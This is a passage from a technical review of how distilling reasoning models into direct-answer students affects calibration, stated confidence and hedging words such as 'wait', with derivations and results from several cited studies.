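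The argument applies here only if the student cannot do internally what the teacher did in writing. In information theory, anything computable from the question is treated as already known, but a model that must answer at once may be unable to compute it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) draws a similar test from robotics: extra information is safe to learn from if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful if the student has to presuppose it. In the paper's example of success, a self-driving car with only a camera learned from a teacher that saw the exact layout of the scene. The car could recover most of what it needed from the image.

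Whether a student can reach the result of its teacher's reasoning without writing out the steps depends on the task. Yu and colleagues' student nearly matched its teacher at tracking coin flips, so copying a calibrated teacher's confidence would have done little harm. In grade-school mathematics, copying it would have left the student overconfident by about 46 points.

The choice of loss also matters. Suppose again that 70% of the teacher's traces end in Denmark, 20% in Sweden and 10% in Norway, and that each leaves the teacher 98% sure of its conclusion, with 1% on each alternative. A student that can choose any probabilities minimises the average forward KL divergence by averaging the teacher's probabilities over traces, which gives 69%, 20% and 11%. It minimises the average reverse divergence with a normalised geometric mean,

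p(y) ∝ exp[Σ w_z log q_z(y)], summed over traces z,

where w_z is how often the teacher writes trace z and q_z(y) is the probability it then gives to answer y. The result is 86%, 9% and 5%. If each trace left the teacher 99.8% sure, the forward student would stay at 70% on Denmark, but the reverse student would rise to 95%. Reverse KL can therefore make a student overconfident even if the teacher's only advantage is the trace it happened to write.

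A last requirement applies to stated confidence: the training text must include some. Yu and colleagues' targets contained only answers, so their student had no confidence scores to copy. The demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues put in the teacher's prompt, by contrast, could end with "Confidence: 1.0". (Their proposed remedy, CaOPD, overwrites that number with the student's own success rate.)

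### Stated confidence after SDFT and SDPO

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing methods. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt includes a correct demonstration from the dataset. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), it includes one of the model's own attempts that passed an automatic check. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and, separately, on choosing the right software tool for a user's request. In both tasks, they prompted the student to reason before answering, so the experiments did not test direct answers.

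| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Qwen, tool use | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 | 0.504 |
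| Olmo, science | None | 33.8% | 83.1% | 49.3 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 31.9 | 0.505 |
| Olmo, tool use | None | 54.4% | 91.1% | 36.7 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 98.1% | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 98.5% | 30.5 | 0.494 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and expands the overconfidence gap. Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the untrained models, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank in all eight. ECE and Brier score also improved every time. SPR, their measure of discrimination, rose in six cases and fell in two. The larger fall was for Qwen on tool use under SDFT, where most right and wrong answers tied in confidence. SDPO raised SPR on the same task.

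A narrower version of their claim holds up, which is that SDFT made Qwen more confident in the science answers it got wrong. Before training, Qwen got 69.0% of the questions wrong and had a Brier score of 0.559. Each wrong answer adds its squared confidence to that score, so the average confidence of the wrong answers was at most √(0.559 / 0.690), or 90%. After SDFT, mean confidence was 97.2% and accuracy was 49.1%. Even if every right answer had 100% confidence, the wrong ones must have averaged at least (0.972 − 0.491) / 0.509, or 94.5%. Qwen also made fewer mistakes after training, though, and the questions it still got wrong were presumably harder. The same calculation gives the same result for both models on tool use under SDFT, and is inconclusive for Olmo on science. It isn't safe to apply it to SDPO, because two of the four reported ECEs are smaller than the corresponding overconfidence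 gap, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers.

The best support for the original claim comes from students tested on a task they had not trained on. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo answered 32.9% of science questions correctly, slightly fewer than before training, while its mean confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%. The gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 49 to 57 points. The gap also widened for Qwen on science and for both models on tool use, but by less than a point each time. Only Olmo on science became more confident without becoming more accurate. Qwen's confidence and accuracy both rose on each task, and Olmo's both fell on tool use, with accuracy falling slightly further.

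Whether the informed teacher caused the overconfidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards attempts that score higher than the model's other attempts at the same question. GRPO has no teacher, yet its ECE was higher than SDPO's in three of the four cases, including 0.353 against 0.286 for Olmo on science. If the information gap were the main cause of the overconfidence, the students with an informed teacher should have been clearly worse. The models were also overconfident by 32 to 59 points before either kind of training.

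Under SDFT, mean confidence stayed near 100% in Qwen3 models as size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe a broader "Scaling Law of Miscalibration" and cite a comparison of 12 leading models, all now superseded. On the science questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was 99.7% and its accuracy was 71.9%. But Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.8% for both confidence and accuracy, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The comparison provides little evidence about distillation because the developers have not disclosed enough about how they trained these models.

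### Doubt in the reasoning trace

Distillation can also change how often expressions of doubt appear in a model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues studied this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of the model that produced the elephant trace. They chose 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then gave it different kinds of help and counted how often its output contained ten words that tend to mark doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe".

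| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| The model's rewrite of a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Shorter responses explain much of the fall in the number of hedges, but the model also hedged about a third as often per token when it had the full solution, including the reasoning trace. Most of the change came from the trace, since a solution without one raised accuracy to 78% but left the rate of hedging almost unchanged. When reasoning is distilled, a teacher that has just finished a trace has the kind of context that reduced hedging most.

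The model picked up the habit in training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 800 correct responses the model had written unaided, and another on 800 it had written with the full solution in view. On AIME 2024, a competition paper with 30 hard problems, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On MATH500, an easier set, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. Every training response was correct, so wrong answers in the data cannot explain the drops.

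On-policy training had a similar effect. SDPO with the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40% of its original value, while GRPO raised it slightly. In a separate count, GPT-5.4 found 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. The loss in accuracy ranged from 12% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on to 46% for Qwen3-1.7B.

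Robert and Qader's review gives a simple account of why an informed teacher discourages hedging. At each token, the training signal is

log [p(token | question, solution, text so far) / p(token | question, text so far)],

which is the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the solution. Knowing the solution makes the steps it contains more likely and makes "wait" less likely, because the teacher has nothing left to deliberate about. The student therefore learns to write "wait" less often. Kim and colleagues' measurements agree: the divergence between student and teacher was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average at the doubt markers, and it was largest at "Hmm".

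One of their AIME examples shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to count the ways of filling a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add to 999 and the three numbers read down add to 99. The SDPO student worked out that each column's digits must add to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It missed a second constraint, that the top row's digits must add to 8. The GRPO model, which kept checking its work, found the constraint and gave the correct answer, 45.

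Losing the hedges did no harm on more repetitive tasks. SDPO improved accuracy on chemistry questions that came in only six types, and it shortened the responses. In mathematics, training on 128 problems or fewer quickly raised scores on those problems and made responses up to eight times shorter, but it hurt accuracy on new problems. A developer who tests a student only on questions like those in training could easily miss this effect.

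Kim and colleagues also checked whether the model's token probabilities had changed along with its wording. SDPO reduced the average entropy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's tokens from 0.378 to 0.248. The loss of the markers explains little of this drop, since they made up only about 1.4% of the tokens in unaided responses. For Qwen3-8B with thinking off, which is closer to a model that answers directly, entropy was essentially unchanged (0.100 before and 0.099 after), although Kim and colleagues describe SDPO as reducing entropy in both models. They did not measure calibration for either model.

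### Whether the lost hedges did any work

A companion paper by Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tests whether hedges are part of the reasoning or just a manner of speaking. The researchers cut off wrong solutions by two base models at different points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. When the models resumed without the phrase, they corrected some attempts that had been cut off early but almost none that were 90% complete. Adding the phrase helped even at that point.

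Reasoning models scored lower when they were discouraged from expressing doubt. Blocking words that signal doubt while two models were writing lowered their scores by around 10%, even though the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800 of its own correct traces, written under an instruction not to express doubt, lowered its AIME 2024 score from 80.0% to 43.3%. Robert and Qader note that AIME scores can differ by 15 points between random seeds, but a fall of 11 problems out of 30 is hard to attribute to noise alone. The training set might be partly responsible, because problems that a model can solve without expressing doubt are probably easier than average.

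In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of hedging words. They penalised these words during GRPO, even in correct responses, without an informed teacher. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that the words contribute to accuracy. But penalising "check" and "alternatively" also discourages the model from checking its work and looking for alternatives, so accuracy may have fallen because the model expressed less doubt or because it searched less.

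Hedges seem to be much less useful as a signal of confidence. The companion paper also examined cases in which a reasoning model questioned its work without having found an error. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts fell on reasoning that was wrong, and larger models did no better. Doubting this often can still be worthwhile if rechecking takes little compute, but a reader who treated each "wait" as a warning would usually be misled. A student that stops writing "wait" may therefore become less accurate on hard problems without its readers losing much information about which answers to trust.

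It is also uncertain whether suppressed hedging explains when self-distillation fails. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a frozen copy of itself as the teacher. The teacher had thinking on, while the student had thinking off and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. This training improved the student's accuracy when it was later tested with thinking on, but accuracy fell when the student instead wrote long traces during training. The informed teacher discouraged reconsideration words such as "wait" in both arrangements, so this cannot by itself explain the opposite results. Relaxing the loss on those words also barely changed how often the student used them.

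Their control without a reference solution is close to the case at issue because the teacher's only advantage was its thinking mode, but the teacher only scored the student's text and did not first write its own trace. This control produced much of the gain in accuracy, an improvement of 1.8 points on problems like those in training. A teacher that saw the answer to a different problem produced almost the same gain, 1.7 points. With thinking off, the student trained without a reference scored 10.8 points higher than one whose teacher had seen full traces. But it also wrote longer responses, and it scored lower than the other student when the researchers graded only the first 4,000 or so tokens, so it was probably still doing much of its reasoning in writing.

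## The case that a direct answer can keep the uncertainty of the reasoning it replaces

Zhang and colleagues trained student models to write the confidence scores of a better-informed teacher. A student trained only on answers has no scores to copy, but may be better off without them. If the teacher reaches different answers to the same question in different reasoning traces, the student's training labels contain that disagreement even after the traces have been removed. The hope is that the student can store the disagreement as probabilities.

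Write p for the teacher and s for the student. For a question x, the teacher samples a trace z and then an answer y. The developer discards the trace and trains the student on y with the usual cross-entropy loss. Averaged over everything the teacher might have written, the loss is

−Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z) log s(y | x), summed over traces z and answers y.

The student never sees the trace, so s(y | x) is the same for all of them and one can sum over traces first. That leaves

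−Σ p(y | x) log s(y | x), where p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

and p(y | x) is the teacher's answer distribution. This loss equals the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change, plus the forward KL divergence from teacher to student, which is zero only when the two distributions match. So the loss is lowest when a single pass of the student gives each answer the probability that the teacher gives it over all its traces. How sure the teacher was at the end of any one trace drops out.

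### Seven traces out of ten

Suppose the teacher writes ten traces for one question. Seven end in A and three in B, and after each the teacher states 95% confidence in whatever it has just concluded. (These numbers are invented.)

If the developer trains the student on all ten answers, each of the seven As raises the student's score for A in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the probability it gives A, and each of the three Bs lowers that score in proportion to s. These effects cancel when 7(1 − s) = 3s, which gives s = 70%. The student's average loss would be 0.61 at 70% and 0.93 at 95%.

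If the developer takes a majority vote first, as Yu and colleagues did, the ten answers become a single label, A. Training then pushes the student's probability of answering A toward 100%, because no other answers remain to lower it.

A third developer keeps all ten answers and leaves the stated confidence in the text. Every example ends in "95%", whichever answer comes before it, so the student learns to write 95%. Its answers still split 70 to 30, so its probabilities keep the teacher's uncertainty even though its stated confidence is too high.

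Developers often sample only one answer per question, and then the result depends on how the student generalises. If the teacher's answers split 7 to 3 on each of a thousand questions, and one answer is sampled for each, about 700 labels will be the teacher's usual answer and 300 will not. A student that cannot predict which questions got the unusual label does best by assigning 70% probability to the usual answer on every question. A student that trains long enough to memorise the examples can reach 100% on every label, including the 300 unusual ones, and the derivation is then no use for predicting how confident it will be on new questions.

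### Why next-token training can calibrate answers

A model that matches its teacher does not necessarily match the truth. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when a model's answer distribution matches the truth without training aimed at calibration. They sample 50 responses to a question and group the ones that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. They call a model *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches its accuracy.

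The theory concerns *base models*, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Scaling its top answer down to 60% on those questions would lower its average loss by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

A miscalibrated model's loss could therefore still be lowered. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when rescaling the probability of its top answer, by an amount that depends only on its confidence, would not lower the loss. They then assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

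Whether the rescaling is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own answer when it begins to write. A model that writes one token at a time can make Paris less likely only by changing the probabilities of its first tokens, so it must already be able to estimate how likely it is to answer Paris. It can do this without being able to tell which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can make such estimates at every point in its response could do the rescaling with a small extra circuit. They do not prove that training would find the circuit, and they present the whole argument as a conjecture.

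The conjecture predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. This prediction doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. Suppose A has a 70% chance of being right, B has 30%, and the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it gives A with probability s, its average reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest when s is 100%, so the model does best by always answering A. Written reasoning is also a problem for calibration. It helps because the model can't yet determine its answer, so at the first token of a hard mathematics problem the model can't predict which answer it will reach.

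More than 650 evaluations supported this fairly well. They covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example responses had fairly small calibration errors. The version then trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses had a much larger error.

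Base models that reasoned in writing about mathematics were also poorly calibrated, but they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, yet its share of the samples was well below 100%. The wrong answers were scattered, so the right one still got the most votes. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

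### A possible way back to calibration

A student that answers in a few tokens, without a reasoning trace, has its answer distribution ready as soon as it starts to write. Distillation might therefore restore the condition for calibration that written reasoning removed, though Nakkiran and colleagues neither draw nor test this inference from the theory. The predicted calibration is also relative to the training labels. If those labels are a teacher's answers, then among questions where the student assigns its top answer a probability of 70%, the teacher should give the same answer about 70% of the time, but that answer may be correct more or less often.

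The inference also assumes that cross-entropy training stops before the loss on new data begins to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the severe overconfidence of some image classifiers to training past that point. A fine-tuning run that makes many passes over a small set of distilled answers could easily do the same. Many students also start from a model that reinforcement learning has made overconfident. The Mistral comparison does not show whether cross-entropy training can undo that, because the preference training came last in that comparison.

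One of their experiments is nearly the same as the training run in the derivation. They added a small set of trainable weights to base Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and trained these weights on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, so that the student would immediately give the answer the original model would have reached. They used 50 sampled answers per problem, without filtering. On 2,000 held-out problems, they subtracted the entropy of the original model's answers from the student's loss, which gives the KL divergence between the two models' answers. The divergence was small when the original model had answered in a word or a sentence, except for the smallest model's sentence answers. It stayed large when the original model had reasoned in writing, so the student did not reach the derivation's minimum on grade-school math.

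A large divergence from the teacher does not make the student overconfident. Suppose the teacher always answers 42 and the student gives 42 a probability of 1%. The divergence is 4.6 whether the student spreads the other 99% over a hundred numbers or puts it all on 41, but the student is badly overconfident only in the second case. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of the original models but not of the distilled students.

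### Students match the target they were trained on

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how the choice of target affects calibration, although it does not involve reasoning. The study trained small language models from scratch on the next-token predictions of larger ones. The teachers were very well calibrated at predicting text, with an ECE of 0.4% to 0.6%. Some students with 198 million parameters learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, and others learned only from its most likely token.

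| Student's training target | Checked against the actual text | Checked against the teacher's most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full probabilities | Calibrated | Underconfident |
| Teacher's most likely token | Overconfident | Calibrated |

Each student was calibrated against its own target. The student that learned from its teacher's most likely token gave probabilities that were accurate for the teacher's choices but overconfident for the text, which is less predictable. In the seven-of-ten example, the majority vote corresponds to the most likely token.

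The difference widened when Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion. Students trained on the full probabilities became better calibrated against the text, while those trained on the most likely token became worse. A larger dataset is therefore unlikely to fix the overconfidence that comes from training on majority answers. In the same experiments, the forward KL divergence, which the derivation uses, consistently produced better students than the reverse.

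### Compressing many passes into one

In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) wanted to put a teacher's answer distribution into a single response. They first checked whether the distribution was useful by sampling increasing numbers of reasoning traces from eight models on 10,000 problems. Accuracy soon levelled off, while ECE kept falling and ended below 10% for most models. Part of that fall is automatic, because with one trace ECE equals the error rate. 10% is also a lenient threshold, so the result is compatible with the miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in reasoning models.

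They then trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on distributions of their own answers. Each training response lists the most common answers to a problem, each preceded by one of the original solutions. A small added module learns to predict each answer's share. The table gives the ECE of the top answer on MATH500 and two years of the AIME competition.

| Method | 4B, MATH500 | 4B, AIME | 8B, MATH500 | 8B, AIME |
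|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 16.4% | 83.3% | 15.4% | 76.8% |
| Prompt asking for several answers with probabilities | 39.9% | 87.5% | 20.2% | 74.0% |
| Distilled student, one response | 9.0% | 40.2% | 8.1% | 28.1% |
| 100 sampled solutions | 3.2% | 19.5% | 4.3% | 11.9% |

The student closed between 56% and 75% of the gap between using one solution and using 100, but it reasoned in writing to do so. On MATH500, the 4-billion-parameter student wrote 1,013 tokens per response, compared with 754 for one ordinary solution. The paper uses "one pass" to mean one call to the model, so these results show that a model can learn its own answer distribution, but not whether it can do so without writing out its reasoning.

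A second version of the method does produce direct answers. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, and its teacher averaged the probabilities from several sampled versions of its own weights. On six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, the student's ECE was 2.3% to 9.2%, against 2.6% to 9.9% for the teacher and 7.0% to 17.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The student was better calibrated than its teacher on five of the six. As with traces, the student's target is an average over passes that disagree. The task is easier, though, because the teacher also answers directly, so the student has no reasoning to absorb.

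In *General Decision Models* (2026), Duan, Lin and colleagues studied student models that answer directly after learning from a reasoning teacher. They had a Qwen model reason about questions with a fixed list of options, recorded its probabilities over the options at the end of its reasoning, and trained the same model to produce those probabilities at its first answer token. The training did not use the correct answers, which makes this a cleaner test than GLiDE in one respect. They evaluated the students on nearly 11,000 questions.

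| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| Distilled 27B student | 79.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 61.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 70.7% | 17.2% |
| Distilled 4B student | 71.9% | 8.4% |

The larger student kept almost all of the accuracy that reasoning had added, and it was very well calibrated. A model can evidently train only on the conclusions of its own reasoning and then answer directly without becoming overconfident. The comparison of ECEs is limited evidence because the ordinary models wrote their probabilities as text, which is often the worse signal, while the students' probabilities were read from the answer token. A fairer test would compare the student's probabilities with its teacher's answer distribution over many reasoning traces.

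Calibration on questions with a right answer may also not carry over to questions about chance. Duan and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options in a single pass and had an ECE of 5.3% on the main benchmark. They gave it 100 problems in which the chances of four outcomes followed from stated counts. Jev picked the most likely outcome every time, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true figure was 36%. A model trained to name the most likely outcome would do this, for the same reason that a majority vote produces 100% in the seven-of-ten example. Jev is available only through a hosted interface, so this explanation is a guess.

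### A student too weak to follow its teacher

The derivation assumes that the student can assign any probabilities to the answers to each question. A real student has to compute them in one pass, and it will be unable to do some of what the teacher did in writing. Suppose that the answer to a type of problem is 12 half the time and 15 the other half, depending on a step of arithmetic that the student cannot do in one pass. The teacher does the step and is always right. The student cannot tell the two cases apart, so its loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability of 50%. In general, the student minimizes its loss by averaging the teacher's distribution over all the questions it cannot tell apart.

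Such a student is less confident than its teacher and also less often right, so it can still be calibrated, though it loses accuracy and discrimination. The small language models of Busbridge and colleagues fit this description. Those that learned from the full probabilities had the most trouble matching their teachers where the teachers were most confident, but they were still well calibrated against the text.

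Single-pass arithmetic gives some idea of the uncertainty the student would have to express. Duan and colleagues asked Jev for quotients to the nearest whole number, choosing divisions that fell close to a rounding boundary. Jev was exactly right on 44% of them and within one on 97%, while Qwen3.8-27B was exactly right on 98% when it reasoned. Jev had evidently narrowed most problems down to neighbouring whole numbers, and an ideal confidence signal would have divided its probability between them. Duan and colleagues scored only Jev's choices on these problems, so the results do not show whether its confidence was divided this way.

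In practice, weaker students seem to be less well calibrated. Duan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student had an ECE more than five times that of the larger one, and the smallest GLiDE models were also worse calibrated than the big ones. The averaging argument assumes that training has found the best probabilities the student can represent, and it covers only questions like those in training. Calibration can worsen on other questions, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' direct-answer student. After training on elementary science questions, the student had an ECE of 2.6% on new questions of the same kind. On college chemistry and physics, its accuracy dropped from 88% to 40%, and its ECE rose to 13.7% and 15.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave ECEs of 32.5% and 38.4% on the college questions, so distilling the uncertainty still helped.

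On knowledge questions, the GLiDE models can choose "I don't know" as an answer. Allahyar and colleagues set the training targets for that option from the student's confidence before the final stage of training, rather than from the teacher's uncertainty, because they hold that a model should abstain when its own knowledge is insufficient. A larger teacher may be sure of a fact that the student has never learned.

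### A teacher that agrees with itself while wrong

If nine of ten traces make the same mistake, the student learns to assign the wrong answer a probability of 90%. Sampling more traces from the teacher would not correct this. Agreement among traces is evidence of correctness to the extent that their errors are independent, and errors from a shared false belief are not. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a test built from common misconceptions falls outside the conditions of their theory, so even a base model could be miscalibrated on it.

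The teachers that developers would want to distil are also the ones whose calibration is most suspect, because most reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the 4-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 19.5% on the AIME problems, even with 100 samples. A student that reproduced that answer distribution perfectly would have the same calibration error.

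Correct answers can help where they are available. Allahyar and colleagues replaced the soft labels in GLiDE's final stage when the teachers had agreed on a wrong answer, but the student's gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead tries to fix the model whose answers disagree. It adds a second reward to the correctness reward in reinforcement learning, meant to make sampled answers agree when they are right and not when they are wrong. Unfiltered distillation from a teacher with that property would be much safer.

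Learning the teacher's answer distribution faithfully can also make a student underconfident. When base models reasoned about grade-school mathematics, their most common answer had only a modest plurality but was right nearly every time. Training a student on that answer alone would bring its confidence closer to the truth on such questions, provided that it could learn the answers at all. In the seven-of-ten example, 70% is therefore the right target only if the majority answer is correct on 70% of the questions where the teacher splits 7 to 3. A developer can check this by grouping questions with known answers according to how the teacher's traces split.

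### Probabilities that users never see

If a student model assigns answer A a probability of 70% and the software always picks the most probable answer, the user will see "A" every time the question is asked. An answer with a probability of 99% would look the same. Zhang and colleagues' criticism of overconfident text would then still apply, even if the student's probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

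How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A company that runs the student itself can read the probabilities and act on them. When Allahyar and colleagues accepted only the answers to which GLiDE gave a probability of at least 80%, they kept 68% of the answers, and 95.0% of those were right, compared with 81.5% overall. The rest could go to a slower model or a person. The same answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the answer, but sampling many answers takes few tokens when they are short. Twenty answers as short as those of Yu and colleagues' mathematics student come to about 360 tokens, less than half the length of an ordinary Qwen3-4B solution to a MATH500 problem.

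Someone who reads the output in a chat window can do none of this. Xi and colleagues faced the same limit with a probe, which can't be used through an interface that returns only text. They used the probe to relabel the stated confidence in training examples for a student that still reasons. A direct-answer student would also have to learn to put its uncertainty into words, and sampled answers alone contain no examples of this.

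## Whether reasoning gives better confidence in the first place

A student that answers directly cannot write down the doubts that its teacher wrote in its reasoning trace. Removing the trace could make the student's confidence less informative if the teacher's confidence depended on it, but the student loses little if the teacher is just as overconfident with a trace as without one. The evidence on whether traces help comes from comparisons between existing models, or between two modes of one model. None of these experiments trained a student to skip its reasoning, so they show how much a student could lose but don't measure its actual loss.

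### Stated confidence with and without a trace

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models built on the same bases, using six question sets. They report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In their tables, the reasoning model has a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 32 comparisons. In three of the other four, it had a lower AUROC, and in the fourth, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart (0.105 against 0.094).

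Qwen3-32B should give the cleanest comparison because it can run with thinking on or off. In the main results, its ECE on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is 0.207 with thinking off and 0.063 with thinking on. However, the thinking-on figures match those of a different model, QwQ, to the last digit on all six question sets, presumably because of a copying error. Qwen3's row is more likely to be the wrong one, since it lists accuracy on TriviaQA as 76.8%, while the appendix twice lists it as 74.2%. The appendix results for Qwen3, from tests where models stated their confidence only as a phrase or only as a number, look sound.

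| Form of confidence | Thinking | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Off | 0.169 | 0.673 | 0.370 | 0.600 |
| Phrase | On | 0.079 | 0.778 | 0.246 | 0.710 |
| Number | Off | 0.238 | 0.739 | 0.379 | 0.659 |
| Number | On | 0.169 | 0.808 | 0.380 | 0.725 |

Thinking still improved the models' confidence estimates, and accuracy with and without it never differed by more than 3.5 points, so better answers explain little of the gain. The gain in discrimination is more robust than the gain in calibration. When the models gave their confidence as a number, reasoning raised AUROC for all four model families on both question sets, but it improved ECE on NonambigQA for only one family. The calibration gain seems to depend partly on giving the model a list of confidence phrases to choose from.

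Since Qwen3 still wrote out steps with thinking off, the closest test of answering without reasoning is the one in which Yoon and colleagues closed R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's trace at the start. Accuracy fell only slightly, but confidence became much less reliable. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.150 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.689. On NonambigQA, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.359 and AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.618. These losses may overstate the effect of distillation, because the model had learned to write a trace before every answer, and a student trained to answer directly might do better.

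Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had no such benefit. Yoon and colleagues interrupted each model at eleven points, from the start of its reasoning to the end, and made it answer and state its confidence. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the trace grew. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any steps. How much calibration a developer could lose by distilling the reasoning away therefore depends on the teacher. Yu and colleagues' Llama 2 teacher wrote ordinary intermediate text, which on this evidence may not have improved the calibration of its stated confidence.

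### What the trace contributes

Yoon and colleagues tested which part of a reasoning trace matters by editing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and having the model answer again after reading the edited version.

| Text before the answer | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
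| Also without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Also without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

(The last two edits were separate, so the traces without backtracking could still contain hedges.)

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking matter most. Removing them returned ECE to roughly its level with no trace. But both kinds of edited trace also lacked the self-assessment passage, so the fair baseline is the second row. Against that row, AUROC hardly changed, falling by 0.029 on TriviaQA and rising by 0.010 on NonambigQA. The alternatives mostly kept the model's confidence down and did much less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

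A simpler explanation for the rise in confidence is that the editing kept only the parts of the trace that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided case for it. Such a text would probably raise confidence no matter how the model reached the answer. A fairer test would keep the evidence against the answer while still presenting the reasoning in a linear order.

Hedging phrases also lowered confidence without improving discrimination. When Yoon and colleagues removed them, the model stated either 95% or 65% on almost every TriviaQA question, and was usually right when it stated 95% and wrong when it stated 65%. It was overconfident, but its AUROC rose. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that only about a quarter of a reasoning model's doubts fell on faulty reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) similarly reports, from 15,282 traces from 15 models, that training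 a model to think makes it acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgements often either have no relation to whether the answer is right or accompany wrong answers.

For distillation, the drop in AUROC when the trace is removed entirely is more serious than uniform overconfidence. A developer can correct uniform overconfidence by lowering every score, but doing so cannot restore a lost ordering.

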